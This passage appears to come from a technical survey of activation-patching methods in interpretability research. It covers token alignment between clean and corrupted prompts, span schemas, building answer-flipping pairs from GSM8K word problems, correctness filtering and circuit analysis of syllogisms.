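The most direct solution is to choose a replacement with as many tokens as the original. *What's in a Name?* (2026), which studies the shortcuts models take based on the form of drug names, compares real names with versions that contain invented parts. It keeps a set only if the real name and its three altered versions have the same number of tokens, and the full prompts do too, which leaves 168 sets. This requirement limits the choice of edits, because the replacement that best fits the experiment may have the wrong length. In Qwen 2.5, for example, a one-digit price can't become a two-digit one.

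A stricter version of this remedy allows only single-token names and numbers. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (Stoehr, Du and colleagues, 2024) used prompts of equal length with single-token answers. Haklay and colleagues used 32 single-token professions in a test of gender bias. Few natural word problems meet this condition. Llama 3 splits the digits of any number above 999 into multiple tokens, and Qwen 2.5 does so for any number above 9.

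Researchers who train their own models can design the tokeniser to suit the experiment. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* trained small models only on sequences of numbers and gave every integer from 0 to 13,000 its own token. An existing model's tokeniser is already fixed, so this isn't possible there.

Discarding pairs of unequal length avoids rewriting them, but it makes the sample depend on the tokeniser. Questions with rare names or numbers of varying length drop out more often, and two models can end up with different sets of questions. To compare the models fairly, a researcher would have to use only the pairs that align under both tokenisers.

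One can also lengthen the shorter prompt with ordinary text. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, paired problems from GSM-Symbolic, a collection of templates made from GSM8K problems, with problems from a harder version that adds a clause requiring one more calculation. They gave the easier problems an extra clause of the same length that required no calculation. This produced 3,763 pairs, from 87 templates, in which Llama-3.3-70B answered both problems correctly.

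The added clause avoids meaningless tokens, but it takes the prompt further from the published question and may change how the model solves the problem. Qu and Gomes themselves study how irrelevant clauses make models fail, so a researcher who adds a clause should recheck the model's accuracy.

### Padding and approximate matching

Padding adds meaningless tokens to the shorter prompt, and their position determines which parts of the two prompts align. In the Llama 3 version of the ticket sentence, one padding token at the front of the "$5" prompt aligns everything after the price but misaligns the opening words. A token at the end makes the lengths equal but leaves the words after the price misaligned. A token next to "$5" aligns the text on both sides but interrupts the sentence.

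The padding can also change the computation. If the model attends to the padding token, it processes a different text. An attention mask can hide the token, but the position numbers of the words after it may still change. GPT-2 learned a separate vector for each position, so its input changes unless the researcher corrects the numbering. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 represent the distance between tokens. Hidden padding at the front makes little difference to them, but hidden padding in the middle increases the distance between the words on either side.

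*From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) pads prompts that contain a model's written reasoning. The researchers ended the reasoning and the answer with standard phrases, then padded the start of each segment separately until the lengths matched. They warn that padding may change the model's answer, and they discarded samples whose absolute logit difference exceeded 5 after alignment. A sample could still pass this rule after the model's preferred answer changed, for example if its logit difference went from 2 to −2.

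*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses padding for a different comparison, between a prompt and the model's own response to it. The padding makes the two equal in length, but words at matching positions can still play different roles.

When the pair has only one edit, the researcher can count positions from the end of each prompt instead of padding the front. This aligns everything after the edit, and the text before the edit doesn't need patching. The copied vectors still come from a position one or more places away from their destination, which matters most in models like GPT-2.

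Other methods align the prompts less exactly. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, which score responses according to human preferences, pairs a preferred response with a less preferred one, usually of a different length. It cuts the source activations to the length of the target and copies them position by position. Once the responses diverge, tokens at the same position correspond only by chance, so a large effect may come from copying vectors into the wrong positions.

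A fixed prompt template limits this problem. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi et al., 2026) studies how a model chooses between rewards at different times. The researchers picked a model that answers without a separate block of reasoning, partly because this keeps the computation inside a fixed template, where they could align the clean and corrupted runs. If amounts or dates inside a template differ in token count, a researcher could still match the two prompts section by section and map the positions within each section proportionally. For example, the second of four tokens in one prompt's section would map to the third of seven in the other's. Errors can't spread beyond the section, but a number may still map to a neighbouring word.

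### Patching only the last position

The last token before the answer has the same role in both prompts, whatever their lengths. Zhang and Nanda patched only this position for sums, as did Cheng and colleagues for word problems. This avoids aligning the other tokens but can't show where the information came from. *What's in a Name?* reports the effects by position for Meditron3, a medical language model. The largest effect, 0.27, was at the last token of the prompt in layer 25. But the last token of the drug name had an effect of 0.18 in layer 4, while its first token had almost none. A researcher who patched only the end of the prompt would have missed the early processing of the name and the difference between its tokens.

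Qu and Gomes combined last-position patching with patches to the whole question. They paired problems from the same GSM-Symbolic template that had the same length but different numbers. The 80-layer model they used, Llama-3.3-70B, solved both problems in every pair.

One experiment replaced the activations at every question token and let the model write out its reasoning. It measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer moved towards its value in the other run, where 0 means no change and 1 means the full distance. Across 1,387 pairs, the effect was 0.62 at layer 39 and fell to 0.26 at layer 40. After that layer, replacing these activations made much less difference.

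In the other experiment, the model answered directly, and Qu and Gomes patched only the position just before the answer. Across 333 pairs, the effect rose from 0.12 at layer 39 to 0.48 at layer 40. Patching only the attention output at layer 40 gave an effect of 0.32. They conclude that attention heads at this layer move the numbers from the question to the answer position.

Neither experiment alone would support that conclusion. The first shows that the answer stops depending on the question's activations, and the second shows that information about the numbers has reached the end. The comparison is still indirect, because the model wrote out its reasoning in only one experiment and the two used different sets of pairs.

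Replacing the whole question also makes alignment easier. All the question's activations then come from the same source prompt, so the two questions must match only in length and boundaries, not word by word. But the experiment can't show which word in the question carried the number.

### Patching labelled spans

A span is a run of neighbouring tokens that share a role, such as a name or a price. Labelling spans lets a researcher compare the same role across prompts even when its position changes.

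The labels can be simple. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), on how models count the letters in a word, averages patching scores over the positions before, at and after the target word. This combines results from sentences of different lengths. *Lost in Reordering* (2026) instead sorts the tokens of Hindi and Malayalam questions into categories. A language model assigned the categories, language experts checked them, and the researchers patched the tokens in each category separately.

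Haklay and colleagues developed a more general version for circuit discovery. They started from edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection between two components. The usual version adds up a connection's scores across all positions, so a large positive score at one position can cancel a large negative score at another, and small effects at many positions can outweigh a large effect at one.

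To measure the first problem, the researchers ranked the connections in GPT-2 Small on IOI sentences with and without cancellation. The two lists of the top 1% differed in 17.1% of their connections, compared with 3.9% between lists made with the same method from different samples. For the second problem, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

Their solution was to score each position separately, including the attention connections between positions. Averaging these scores over many prompts is easy if every prompt has the same structure and length. For other datasets, they introduced a schema, an ordered list of spans that applies to every prompt. The method works as follows:

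1. The researcher divides the prompts into spans. Every token must belong to exactly one span, and the spans must come in the same order in every prompt. For an IOI sentence, "Mary" and each "John" get their own spans, while "to the store," is a single span.
2. For each prompt, the method estimates the effect of every connection between individual tokens.
3. It adds up the scores of all token-level connections that run between the same two spans.
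4. It averages these sums over all the prompts.
5. It builds a circuit from the connections between spans, starting at the output and repeatedly adding the connection with the largest absolute score.
6. To test the circuit on a particular prompt, it converts each span back into that prompt's tokens.

Steps 3 and 4 correspond to the formula

score(e) = (1/N) Σₓ Σₑ′ gₓ(e′)

where e is a connection between spans, N is the number of prompts, and gₓ(e′) is the score of one of the matching token-level connections in prompt x. Suppose a span contains "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another. If the connection from "war" scores 0.6 and those from the two tokens of "Black Plague" score 0.5 and 0.3, the sums are 0.6 and 0.8, and the average is 0.7. Scores of 0.5 and −0.5 within the same span would still cancel out, so a span shouldn't combine tokens that do different things.

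The researchers also automated the first step with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model received three groups of five prompts, proposed a schema for each group and merged the proposals into one. It then assigned each prompt's tokens to spans, and a program checked that no token was missing and that the order was right. If an assignment failed, the model received a description of the error and tried again. The researchers accepted a schema if it worked on at least 80% of the 15 sample prompts, and required valid assignments for at least 90% of the full dataset.

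A schema based only on the text may not suit the model under study, so in one version the researchers also marked the tokens that most affected that model's output, according to its gradients. For the war prompts, adding these marks led to a schema that separated the first two digits of the first year from the last two, as the human schema did, instead of putting all four in one span. Small circuits then reproduced the model's behaviour better.

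They tested the method on the war prompts, IOI and the gender-bias task, using 500 prompts to find each circuit and another 500 to evaluate it. The position-aware circuits matched the full model's predictions with far fewer connections than the usual method needed. Schemas made with the marks did about as well as human-made ones, and sometimes better.

The automation was less reliable than these results suggest. In three attempts at one IOI dataset without the marks, 48%, 92% and 89% of the assignments were valid. The main results use the best attempt for each task, and human checkers agreed with 82–100% of the span labels in those attempts. All three datasets also came from templates, so the experiments don't show that the method works on natural benchmark questions.

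A schema combines scores from different pairs after each pair has been aligned, so it doesn't align a clean prompt with its corrupted version. For IOI, the researchers kept the sentence structure and replaced the names. For the gender-bias task, they replaced activations with averages instead of using a corrupted prompt. If corresponding spans in the two prompts have different lengths, the researcher still needs a rule for which vectors to copy.

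Stoehr and colleagues avoid fixed positions in another way, by multiplying activations by learned factors. In one version, the factor depends on the activation itself, so the method can scale relevant tokens' activations wherever they occur. This works with prompts of varying lengths, but it rescales existing activations rather than transferring information from a second prompt.

### A span schema for a word problem

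One GSM8K problem, which Qu and Gomes use as their example, concerns Janet's ducks. They lay 16 eggs a day, of which she eats three and bakes four into muffins. She sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18 dollars a day. The table divides the problem into spans and applies the same schema to an invented problem about an orchard, with the answer (120 − 10 − 20) × 3 = 270:

| Span | Janet's problem | Orchard problem |
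|---|---|---|
| Producer | Janet's ducks lay | Marco's orchard yields |
| Output | 16 | 120 |
| Unit | eggs per day. | apples per day. |
| First use | She eats | He gives |
| First amount | three | ten |
| Second use | for breakfast … with | to neighbours and makes cider with |
| Second amount | four | twenty |
| Sale | . She sells the remainder … for | . He sells the rest for |
| Price | $2 | $3 |
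| Price unit | per fresh duck egg. | per apple. |
| Question | How much in dollars … market? | How much money does he make each day? |
| Final token | Last token before the answer | Last token before the answer |

Each quantity has its own span because any quantity could be the one that changes between the two prompts. The words around the quantities can share longer spans, unless the researcher wants to study a verb or the word "remainder".

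To trace the price, the researcher can change $2 to $3 in Janet's problem, which makes the answer 27. The tokens align in all three model families, and the answers differ at the first token even if the model writes one digit at a time. In the orchard problem, changing $3 to $4 makes the answer 360. The researcher patches one span at a time in each pair, then averages the scores for matching spans across pairs. Patching the spans before the price should have no effect. If it has one, the alignment or the code is wrong.

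If the corrupted version of Janet's problem used "3 dollars" instead of "$3", Llama 3 would split the price into two tokens in one prompt and three in the other. The researcher could copy only the digit's vector and match the later spans by counting from the end, but writing "$3" is better because it makes both steps unnecessary.

The detailed schema fits only problems that give the same kinds of facts in the same order. A problem that states the price before the number of eggs would need a separate schema, just as Haklay and colleagues needed separate ones for IOI sentences with the names in a different order. For a mixed set of GSM8K questions, the researcher can use five broader spans: the text before the changed fact, the fact itself, the rest of the statement, the question and the final token. These spans fit any pair that differs in one fact stated before the question, but the rest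 of the statement may contain several quantities, and a single score for that span can't separate their effects.

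## Making the answer change and checking that it did

An answer-flipping edit changes which answer is correct, while an answer-preserving edit, such as replacing "Tom" with "Sam" in the marbles problem, does not. With the edited marbles problem, the logit difference is the logit of "9" minus itself, which is zero in all three runs, so the recovery score is zero divided by zero. Gradient-based estimates also fail, because they multiply the difference between the two prompts' activations by the gradient of the logit difference, and that gradient is zero when the logit difference is always zero.

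Measuring only the logit of "9" doesn't solve the problem, because a model that handles both names gives "9" almost the same logit in both runs. Dividing by such a small difference makes trivial changes look large.

### Uses of answer-preserving edits

These edits are still useful for comparison. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, used them to separate the inputs of a calculation from its result. They gave GPT-J pairs of questions with different numbers and copied activations from one question to the other. In one set of pairs the results could differ, while in the other both questions had the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. A component that carries the numbers should matter in both sets, but one that carries the result should matter only in the first.

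The first-layer MLPs at the number tokens had a large effect in both sets, and the attention effect at the last token peaked at layer 13 in both. Among the MLPs at the last token, layers 19 and 20 had the largest effect when the result varied, but the effect fell sharply when the result stayed the same, and the peak moved to layers 14–18. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that attention brings the numbers to the last token and that the later MLPs produce the result.

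They could measure an effect without a second answer because they used relative changes in probability:

effect = ½ [ (P\*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P\*(r′)) / P\*(r′) ]

Here r is the result of the question that supplies the activations, r′ is the result of the question that receives them, and P and P\* are the probabilities before and after the patch. If r and r′ are the same and the patch multiplies the probability by q, the formula reduces to (q − 1)² / 2q. Doubling and halving the probability both give 0.25, so the score detects a change but not its direction. The formula also shrinks small changes: a 10% rise in probability scores about 0.005, whereas the same rise in r alone would contribute 0.05 if the results differed. Part of the fall between the two sets therefore comes from the formula, and the change in which layers score highest is safer evidence.

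Researchers can also use answer-preserving edits to test whether a finding holds after rewording. They locate a circuit with answer-flipping pairs, then paraphrase the questions and check whether the circuit still accounts for the model's behaviour.

An edit that leaves the correct answer unchanged can still change the model's answer. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) gave GSM8K problems an extra clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the solution, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. When the clause makes a model fail, the pair has two answers, the correct one and the one the model gives to the edited problem. A researcher can then use patching to look for the activations that restore the correct answer.

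### From a benchmark item to an accepted pair

To build an answer-flipping pair from a word problem, a researcher can follow six steps:

1. Write the solution as an expression whose inputs are the numbers in the question.
2. Change one input and leave the others alone.
3. Recompute the answer from the expression.
4. Check that the new answer is a sensible value and doesn't contradict the rest of the text.
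5. Check that the prompts align and that the two answers differ at the token where the score is measured.
6. Run the model on both prompts and see whether it answers both correctly.

If a pair fails at step 4 or 5, the researcher can go back to step 2 and try another number. Doing the same after a failure at step 6 is riskier, because trying numbers until the model succeeds selects for numbers the model handles correctly. The researcher should at least count the attempts.

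### Extracting the solution

SVAMP supplies an expression with every problem, but GSM8K supplies only a worked solution and a final answer, so Cheng and colleagues had to extract its expressions for their behavioural tests. They gave each question and its solution to GPT-4o-mini, which returned the question with letters in place of the relevant numbers, an expression for the answer in those letters, and a mapping from each letter to its original number. A program then put the numbers back into the expression, evaluated it with the Python library sympy, and compared the result with the published answer. The researchers reviewed and corrected the failures by hand.

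One of their printed examples would fail this check. The expression for the orange-drink problem divides by 100, as if the shares of water were percentages, but the rule gives them as two-thirds and three-fifths, so the result is 0.15 litres instead of 15. The error may affect only the printed table, but a researcher who reused that row would compute wrong answers for every edit.

A wrong expression can also pass the check, because the check uses only one set of numbers. In another GSM8K item, Weng earns $12 an hour for babysitting, and the problem is to find how much she earns in 50 minutes. The right expression is 12 × 50/60, which gives 10, but 60 − 50 also gives 10 and would pass. To catch such coincidences, the researcher can solve the edited problem independently and compare that answer with the one the expression gives.

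The expression also accounts only for changes to numbers that were replaced with letters. For the question about average ages in three years, the generated expression includes a fixed 9, so it would still give 45 if "three years" were changed to "five years".

GSM-Symbolic, which Qu and Gomes used for their pairs, records more about each problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates by marking the variables, the values each one can take and the conditions that keep the question and answer valid. A common condition is divisibility, so that the answer is a whole number. They kept the numbers close to the original ranges to test reasoning rather than harder arithmetic.

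The researchers used programs to confirm that none of the original values remained in the template, that the original values satisfied all its conditions and that they led to the published answer. They also read 10 random samples from each template. After testing the models, they reviewed any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly, since a question that nearly every model fails may itself be faulty.

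The dataset has 50 versions of each question, 5,000 in all. Two random versions usually differ in several numbers and names, so to get a pair that differs in a single fact, the researcher has to fix every variable except one and sample only that one. *LPDS* (2026), which tests models on harder versions of the same problems, still uses the templates. It extends the lists of names and objects but keeps the number ranges.

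### The problem about $12 an hour

In Weng's problem, the researcher can change either the minutes or the hourly rate. The table compares edits for a model that stores these numbers as single tokens, such as Llama 3, and one that gives every digit its own token, such as Qwen 2.5:

| Edit | New answer | Numbers as single tokens | Digits as separate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 52 minutes | $10.40 | Fails: not a whole number | Fails: not a whole number |
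| 50 to 55 minutes | $11 | Works | Fails: 10 and 11 both begin with "1" |
| 50 to 40 minutes | $8 | Works | Works |
| 50 to 100 minutes | $20 | Works | Fails: the prompt gains a token |
| $12 to $18 an hour | $15 | Works | Fails: 10 and 15 both begin with "1" |
| $12 to $24 an hour | $20 | Works | Works |

$10.40 is a reasonable amount of money, but Cheng and colleagues told the models to answer with an integer, and no integer is correct here. A model that rounded down would give the clean answer, 10. Dropping the instruction wouldn't help, because "10.40" starts with the same token or tokens as "10". Weng earns $12 an hour, or a dollar every five minutes, so the number of minutes has to be a multiple of five for the answer to be an integer. GSM-Symbolic templates record this kind of condition.

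The change to 40 minutes works with both tokenisers, but the score means something slightly different with each. With Llama 3 it compares "10" with "8", while with Qwen 2.5 it compares "1" with "8", and "1" could also be the start of 11, 12 or 15. The hourly rate is 12, so a patch that made the model copy the rate would look like a recovery of the clean answer. The researcher can check for this by supplying the "1" and looking at which digit the patched model predicts next.

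The prompt also has to end just before the number. Both tokenisers treat a space before a number as a separate token, so after "She earned" the next token might be a space in both runs. If the prompt ends with "She earned $", the next token should be the amount.

Finally, the researcher runs the model on both prompts to check that it answers each correctly. This also catches some answers that were right by luck. A model that subtracted the minutes from 60 would answer the original question correctly, but it would give $20 for 40 minutes, and the pair would fail the check.

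### What CircuitKIT automates

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, present CircuitKIT, a software library that automates parts of this work. The user supplies a table of questions and writes templates for the clean prompt, the corrupted prompt and their answers, which the library fills in row by row. If the table has no corrupted prompts, CircuitKIT can generate them. It has ten strategies for doing so, and users can select five of them by name in a configuration file:

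| Strategy | Edit | Intended effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | Replaces a name with another of the same type | Changes it |
| Token swap | Replaces a content word with a single-token word of the same part of speech | Changes it |
| Role swap | Reverses who does something to whom | Changes it |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the question | Preserves it |
| Distractor | Adds an irrelevant sentence | Preserves it |

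Whether an entity swap changes the answer depends on the question. Replacing "Paris" with "Rome" changes the answer to a question about which country the city is in, but replacing "Weng" with "Maria" in a word problem leaves the answer at $10. As Seth and colleagues describe them, none of the strategies recalculates a numerical answer, so the researcher should supply the corrupted prompts and answers for word problems.

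CircuitKIT can check a dataset before the user spends computing time on it. Its checks include whether the two prompts have equal token counts, each answer is a single token, the model answers correctly often enough, the logit difference gives a usable signal, and any pairs are duplicates. The library then rates the dataset green, yellow or red and suggests fixes. For generated prompts, the user can add checks for label consistency and how far the meaning has shifted. The library also gives a warning or stops with an error if an answer-preserving edit has produced a pair with no contrast.

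By default, CircuitKIT discards pairs with unequal token counts. The user can instead pad the question or turn alignment off. Equal counts aren't enough, as the ticket prices showed, so the user still has to compare the two token lists.

Seth and colleagues tested the library on 334 rows of prompts for studying when a model refuses a request. The length check removed 69 of them, about a fifth, before answer accuracy was even considered. Using the other 265, they found a circuit that recovered 85% of the difference between the model's behaviour on harmful and harmless requests. Paraphrasing didn't change its score. They couldn't test edits that changed the prompt's length, because the alignment check rejected them. That check will often rule out distractors too, since an added sentence adds tokens.

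They also warn that the strategies may find nothing to edit in some prompts, and recommend that users write their own corrupted versions of those prompts. They leave for future work whether generated pairs carry a useful signal on three datasets about safety, truthfulness and stereotypes.

### Methods that need no corrupted prompt

For data with no corrupted version, CircuitKIT offers two methods that use only clean prompts. IBCircuit trains a mask that switches components off, with an objective that favors preserving the model's performance and using few components. CD-T splits each activation into a part that is relevant to the prediction and a part that isn't, and tracks both through the model.

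IBCircuit could use all 334 rows of the refusal data. The circuit it found gave the correct response an average probability of 0.90, compared with 0.87 for the full model. But neither method could show which components respond when 50 minutes becomes 40. They look for components that support the behaviour as a whole, including those a good pair would cancel out.

The methods also pick out different components. Seth and colleagues ran both on IOI sentences in GPT-2 Small, where earlier research had identified 15 important attention heads. CD-T's circuit scored well (0.89 and 1.00) on two tests of whether it reproduced the model's behaviour, but its 15 highest-ranked components included none of those heads. IBCircuit found five of them, and three gradient methods that use pairs found nine or ten. The earlier research had relied partly on patching to find the heads, so the comparison may favour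 methods that use pairs. Still, it shows that a researcher who switches to a clean-only method can't expect to find the same components.

### How many items the correctness filter removes

Keeping only the pairs that a model answers correctly can remove most of a benchmark. Cheng and colleagues report that written reasoning raised Llama-3 8B's accuracy on GSM8K by 64.8 percentage points. Its accuracy without written reasoning was therefore at most 35.2%, or 464 of the 1,319 test questions. The same calculation gives upper limits of 31.5%, 41.6% and 40.3% for the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 models. For each of these models, at least 58% of the questions can't be used for single-pass patching, even before any editing.

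On the templates with two operations, Llama-3 8B's 16.5% accuracy would leave about one problem in six.

Requiring a correct answer to the corrupted prompt removes more pairs. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that changing the numbers in a problem lowers accuracy more than changing the names. Even with written reasoning, Gemma2-9B's accuracy varied by more than 12 percentage points across the 50 versions of their test. For 21 of the 25 models, accuracy on the original questions was on the high side of the range for the new versions. One explanation they offer is that the originals had leaked into the training data. If so, a model may recall the clean answer but have to calculate the corrupted one, so even a pair that passes the filter may involve two different processes.

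Some studies have changed the filter or the model when too little data remained. *Failure by Interference* relaxed its requirement on counterfactual prompts for model-task combinations where no prompts met it. This allowed a comparison across all combinations, but in the relaxed cases the measure was no longer guaranteed to stay at or above −1, which makes the scores harder to compare.

Stolfo and colleagues faced a similar problem with three-operand arithmetic, on which GPT-J's accuracy was below 10%. They instead fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on a small set of these questions, and it reached about 40%. The middle-to-late MLPs at the last token showed the effect seen in the simpler sums only after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning made the experiment possible by changing the model's computation, so the result describes the fine-tuned model, not the original.

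### Do circuits explain a model's errors?

A study of correct answers might still explain a model's errors if the model uses the same components in both cases and errs by chance. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* by checking whether circuits reproduce a model's exact wrong answers.

They ran each circuit normally and replaced the activations outside it with either averages or activations from another prompt. They then compared the circuit's choice from a fixed list of answers with the full model's choice, separately for prompts the model had answered correctly and incorrectly. A correct answer from the circuit counted as a disagreement if the model was wrong.

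The tests covered IOI sentences in GPT-2 Small, argument-name completion in Python documentation with a four-layer model, and ARC and subtraction tasks from MIB. The ARC tests used MIB's counterfactuals that replace letter labels with numbers. The subtraction tests used only Llama 3.1, because Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 split numbers into digits, which rules out choosing from a list of single-token answers.

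Some of the results were as follows. The circuits in the first four rows came from different methods, including manual analysis, and the percentages for ARC refer to the share of the model's connections that the circuit kept:

| Task and circuit | Same choice when the model is right | Same choice when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| IOI, manual circuit | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| IOI, ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% |
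| IOI, EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| IOI, Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| Python documentation, EAP-IG | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| ARC Challenge, Gemma 2, 1% | 80.3% | 54.4% |
| ARC Challenge, Llama 3.1, 2% | 80.0% | 54.9% |

The manual IOI circuit had a normalised score of 0.956 on average logit difference, the usual measure. That score did not reflect the circuit's failure on errors because GPT-2 Small made only 884 errors in 100,000 IOI prompts. With only two possible answers, the circuit gave the correct name whenever it failed to reproduce an error.

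The researchers could partly trace the causes of the missing errors. They added 63 combinations of attention head and position to the manual circuit, which raised its agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on a new set of 26,000 prompts. Agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Many of the recovered errors depended on the object in the sentence, such as "bone" in "gave a bone to". When the researchers supplied the added heads with information from a version that said "snack" instead, the circuit returned to the correct name in 107 of 137 cases. The object doesn't affect who receives it, so researchers studying correct answers would have little reason to include the heads that respond to it.

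These results don't show that filtering causes the gap. Zhang and colleagues included the model's errors in the data they used to find their ARC circuits. For Gemma 2 on ARC Challenge, errors made up 430 of 1,119 examples, and the circuits still reproduced correct answers better than errors. In a separate IOI experiment, giving errors half the total weight raised agreement on them from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. A circuit found without the filter may therefore still not explain the errors.

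Some of the gap also arises because a model's errors tend to have small margins between the top two answers, so a slight change to the computation can change the model's answer. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that had similar margins, several of the ARC gaps shrank. For Llama 3.1 in the table's last row, agreement on the matched correct answers was 46.7%, lower than on the errors. But gaps of 15–21 percentage points remained for Gemma 2 on ARC Easy at three circuit sizes, and some gap remained for every IOI circuit.

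### When to filter and what to report

The case for the filter is strong when the goal is to locate where a model carries a fact. Unless the model answers both prompts correctly, the researcher doesn't know what a recovered logit difference means. Errors can also have many causes, and averaging over them may produce a map that describes none of them. The filter also removes some lucky answers, as Weng's problem showed.

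With this filter, the finding applies only to questions the model can already solve. If Llama-3 8B solves at most 35% of GSM8K without written reasoning, patching the solved questions can't establish how it processes GSM8K questions in general. The filter also selects for large margins, which may make the effects look more stable than they would be on harder items. If different questions pass the filter for two models, the models may appear to use different mechanisms when only the questions differ.

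A reasonable compromise is to use filtered pairs for the main analysis and study the errors separately. Suppose a model answers correctly for 50 minutes but outputs $20 instead of $8 for 40 minutes. The researcher can measure the logit of "8" minus the logit of "20" on the second prompt while patching in activations from a related problem that the model solves. If a patch restores "8", it helps locate the failure. Pooling this result with the filtered pairs would mix two experiments, because the score for those pairs measures movement between two correct answers.

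A paper that filters its pairs should tell readers what it discarded:

- the number of items at the start and the number lost at each step, with separate counts for invalid answers, misaligned tokens, answers with the same first token, errors on the clean prompt and errors on the corrupted prompt
- how the kept and discarded items compare in number of steps, length, size of the numbers and the model's margin
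- how many replacement values the researcher tried for each item, and whether the model's answers influenced the choice
- whether the main result holds under a looser filter, or on the items that every model in the comparison can solve

If a paper proposes a circuit, Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting its agreement with the model separately for the model's correct and incorrect answers, along with the number of prompts in each group, the circuit's size and the method used to replace activations outside it. They also suggest counting how often the circuit makes a different error from the model's. If the correct answer is $8 and the model answers $20, a circuit that answers $8 has left out the cause of the model's mistake, while one that answers $12 has made a different mistake.

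## Logic questions: changing a premise, a rule or the query

A logic question gives some statements and asks what follows from them. Here is a small example:

- If the road is blocked, the school is closed.
- The road is blocked.
- Is the school closed?

The first two lines are premises. The first is a rule, which states what follows if a condition holds, and the second is a fact. The query is the claim in question, here that the school is closed. A derivation is the series of steps from the premises to the answer. In this case it has one step, which applies the rule to the fact. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, even if the premises are in fact false.

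An edit can leave a logic question without a yes-or-no answer even though its premises are consistent. If the fact changes to "The road is not blocked", the answer becomes undetermined rather than "no", because the school could be closed for another reason.

Researchers have built patching pairs by editing logic problems in three places:

| Place of the edit | What stays the same | What patching can trace |
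|---|---|---|
| A term that links two premises | The other terms and the start of the conclusion | How the model connects the premises |
| The query | All the rules and facts | How the model finds the rule and fact it needs |
| A rule or fact behind a worked deduction | Most of the problem | How the model chooses its next step |

### Breaking the link in a syllogism

A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises that share a term, called the middle term. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) gave GPT-2 Medium prompts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", which the model should complete with "C". They measured the logit of "C" minus the logit of "B", the middle term.

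The researchers made the corrupted prompt by replacing the second B with a new letter, as in "All A are B. All D are C. Therefore, all A are". Nothing connects A to C, so the correct completion is "B", which repeats the first premise. The edit changes one token, and both possible answers still appear in the prompt. They used 90 prompts, all 15 tokens long.

Patching showed that information about the second B moves to the position of C, largely through one attention head in layer 11. This head lowers the logit of whatever letter it attends to. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model is initially biased towards "B", because "B" followed "All A are" in the first premise. The layer 11 head then suppresses the repeated letter, and later heads carry "C" to the end of the prompt. They describe this as error correction and note that it differs from how a human expert would apply rules of inference.

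A second type of corruption replaced all three letters, but the scored answers were still the original "C" and "B". This traced how information about the letters themselves moves through the model. At the last position, information favouring "B" appeared from about layer 10 onward, and information favouring "C" from about layer 14. As with the IOI prompts that introduce a third name, neither scored answer is correct on the corrupted prompt.

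Replacing the middle term removes both the logical link and the repetition of B, so the pair can't show which of these the head responds to. A useful control would be "All A are B. Some B are C. Therefore, all A are", which also changes only one token. B still appears twice, but "C" no longer follows, since the Bs that are C may not include any A. If the head suppresses "B" just as strongly here, it is probably responding to the repetition.

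Results on other syllogisms also suggest that the mechanism is narrower than a general rule of logic. Kim and colleagues tested 15 valid forms and found that the circuit was necessary and sufficient for the four on which the model's accuracy was at least 60%. On "No A are B. All C are B. Therefore, no A are", the model's accuracy was 4%. On the main form, its accuracy was only 67%, so the averages probably include many prompts on which the model preferred the wrong letter.

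A compatible pattern appeared in Llama 3.2 1B and in two Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Two small Qwen 2.5 models also suppressed the middle term, but at the last token.

### When the conclusion is already familiar

Kim and colleagues then replaced the letters with words. One set had true premises, such as "All men are humans. All humans are mortal." The other had false ones, such as "All pilots are people. All people are blond." They used only single-token words, which kept every prompt at 15 tokens.

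Removing the circuit found with letters lowered performance on both sets. Keeping only that circuit restored much of the performance when the premises were true, but not when they were false. The model therefore seems to use additional heads for familiar words.

An answer-preserving edit gave more direct evidence. The subject of these syllogisms ("men" or "pilots") shouldn't affect whether the model prefers the correct completion to the middle term. With letters, changing the subject changed the logit difference by 0.00 on average. With words, the change lowered the difference by an average of 0.66, but the effect varied widely between prompts (a spread of 1.27).

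This matters when a researcher builds pairs from natural sentences. Suppose the corrupted prompt is "All men are humans. All dogs are mortal. Therefore, all men are". The premises no longer support "mortal", but a model could still give that answer from the general knowledge that men are mortal. The clean and corrupted runs would then produce similar outputs, even though the edit was logically sound.

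### Changing the query

In a longer problem, the model has to find the relevant premises before it can use them. *A Implies B* (Hong, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) studies this with problems that have two rules and three facts. In one example, the rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E". A and D are true, B is false, and the question asks for the truth value of C. After seeing several solved examples, the model writes a short proof: "A is true. A or B implies C; C True."

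The researchers changed the query from C to E, which changes one token and leaves every rule and fact in place. The proof should then begin with "D is true", so they could measure the logits of "A" and "D" just before its first word.

In Gemma-2-9B, they identified 13 attention heads in four groups. The first group finds the relevant rule, the second moves that information to the end of the prompt, the third processes the facts, and the fourth selects the letter. To test this circuit, the researchers let only those heads run normally and held the rest at their activations from the other prompt. The logit difference reached 94% of its normal value. When they left out any one group, it was at most 17% of normal, and it was negative in three of the four cases.

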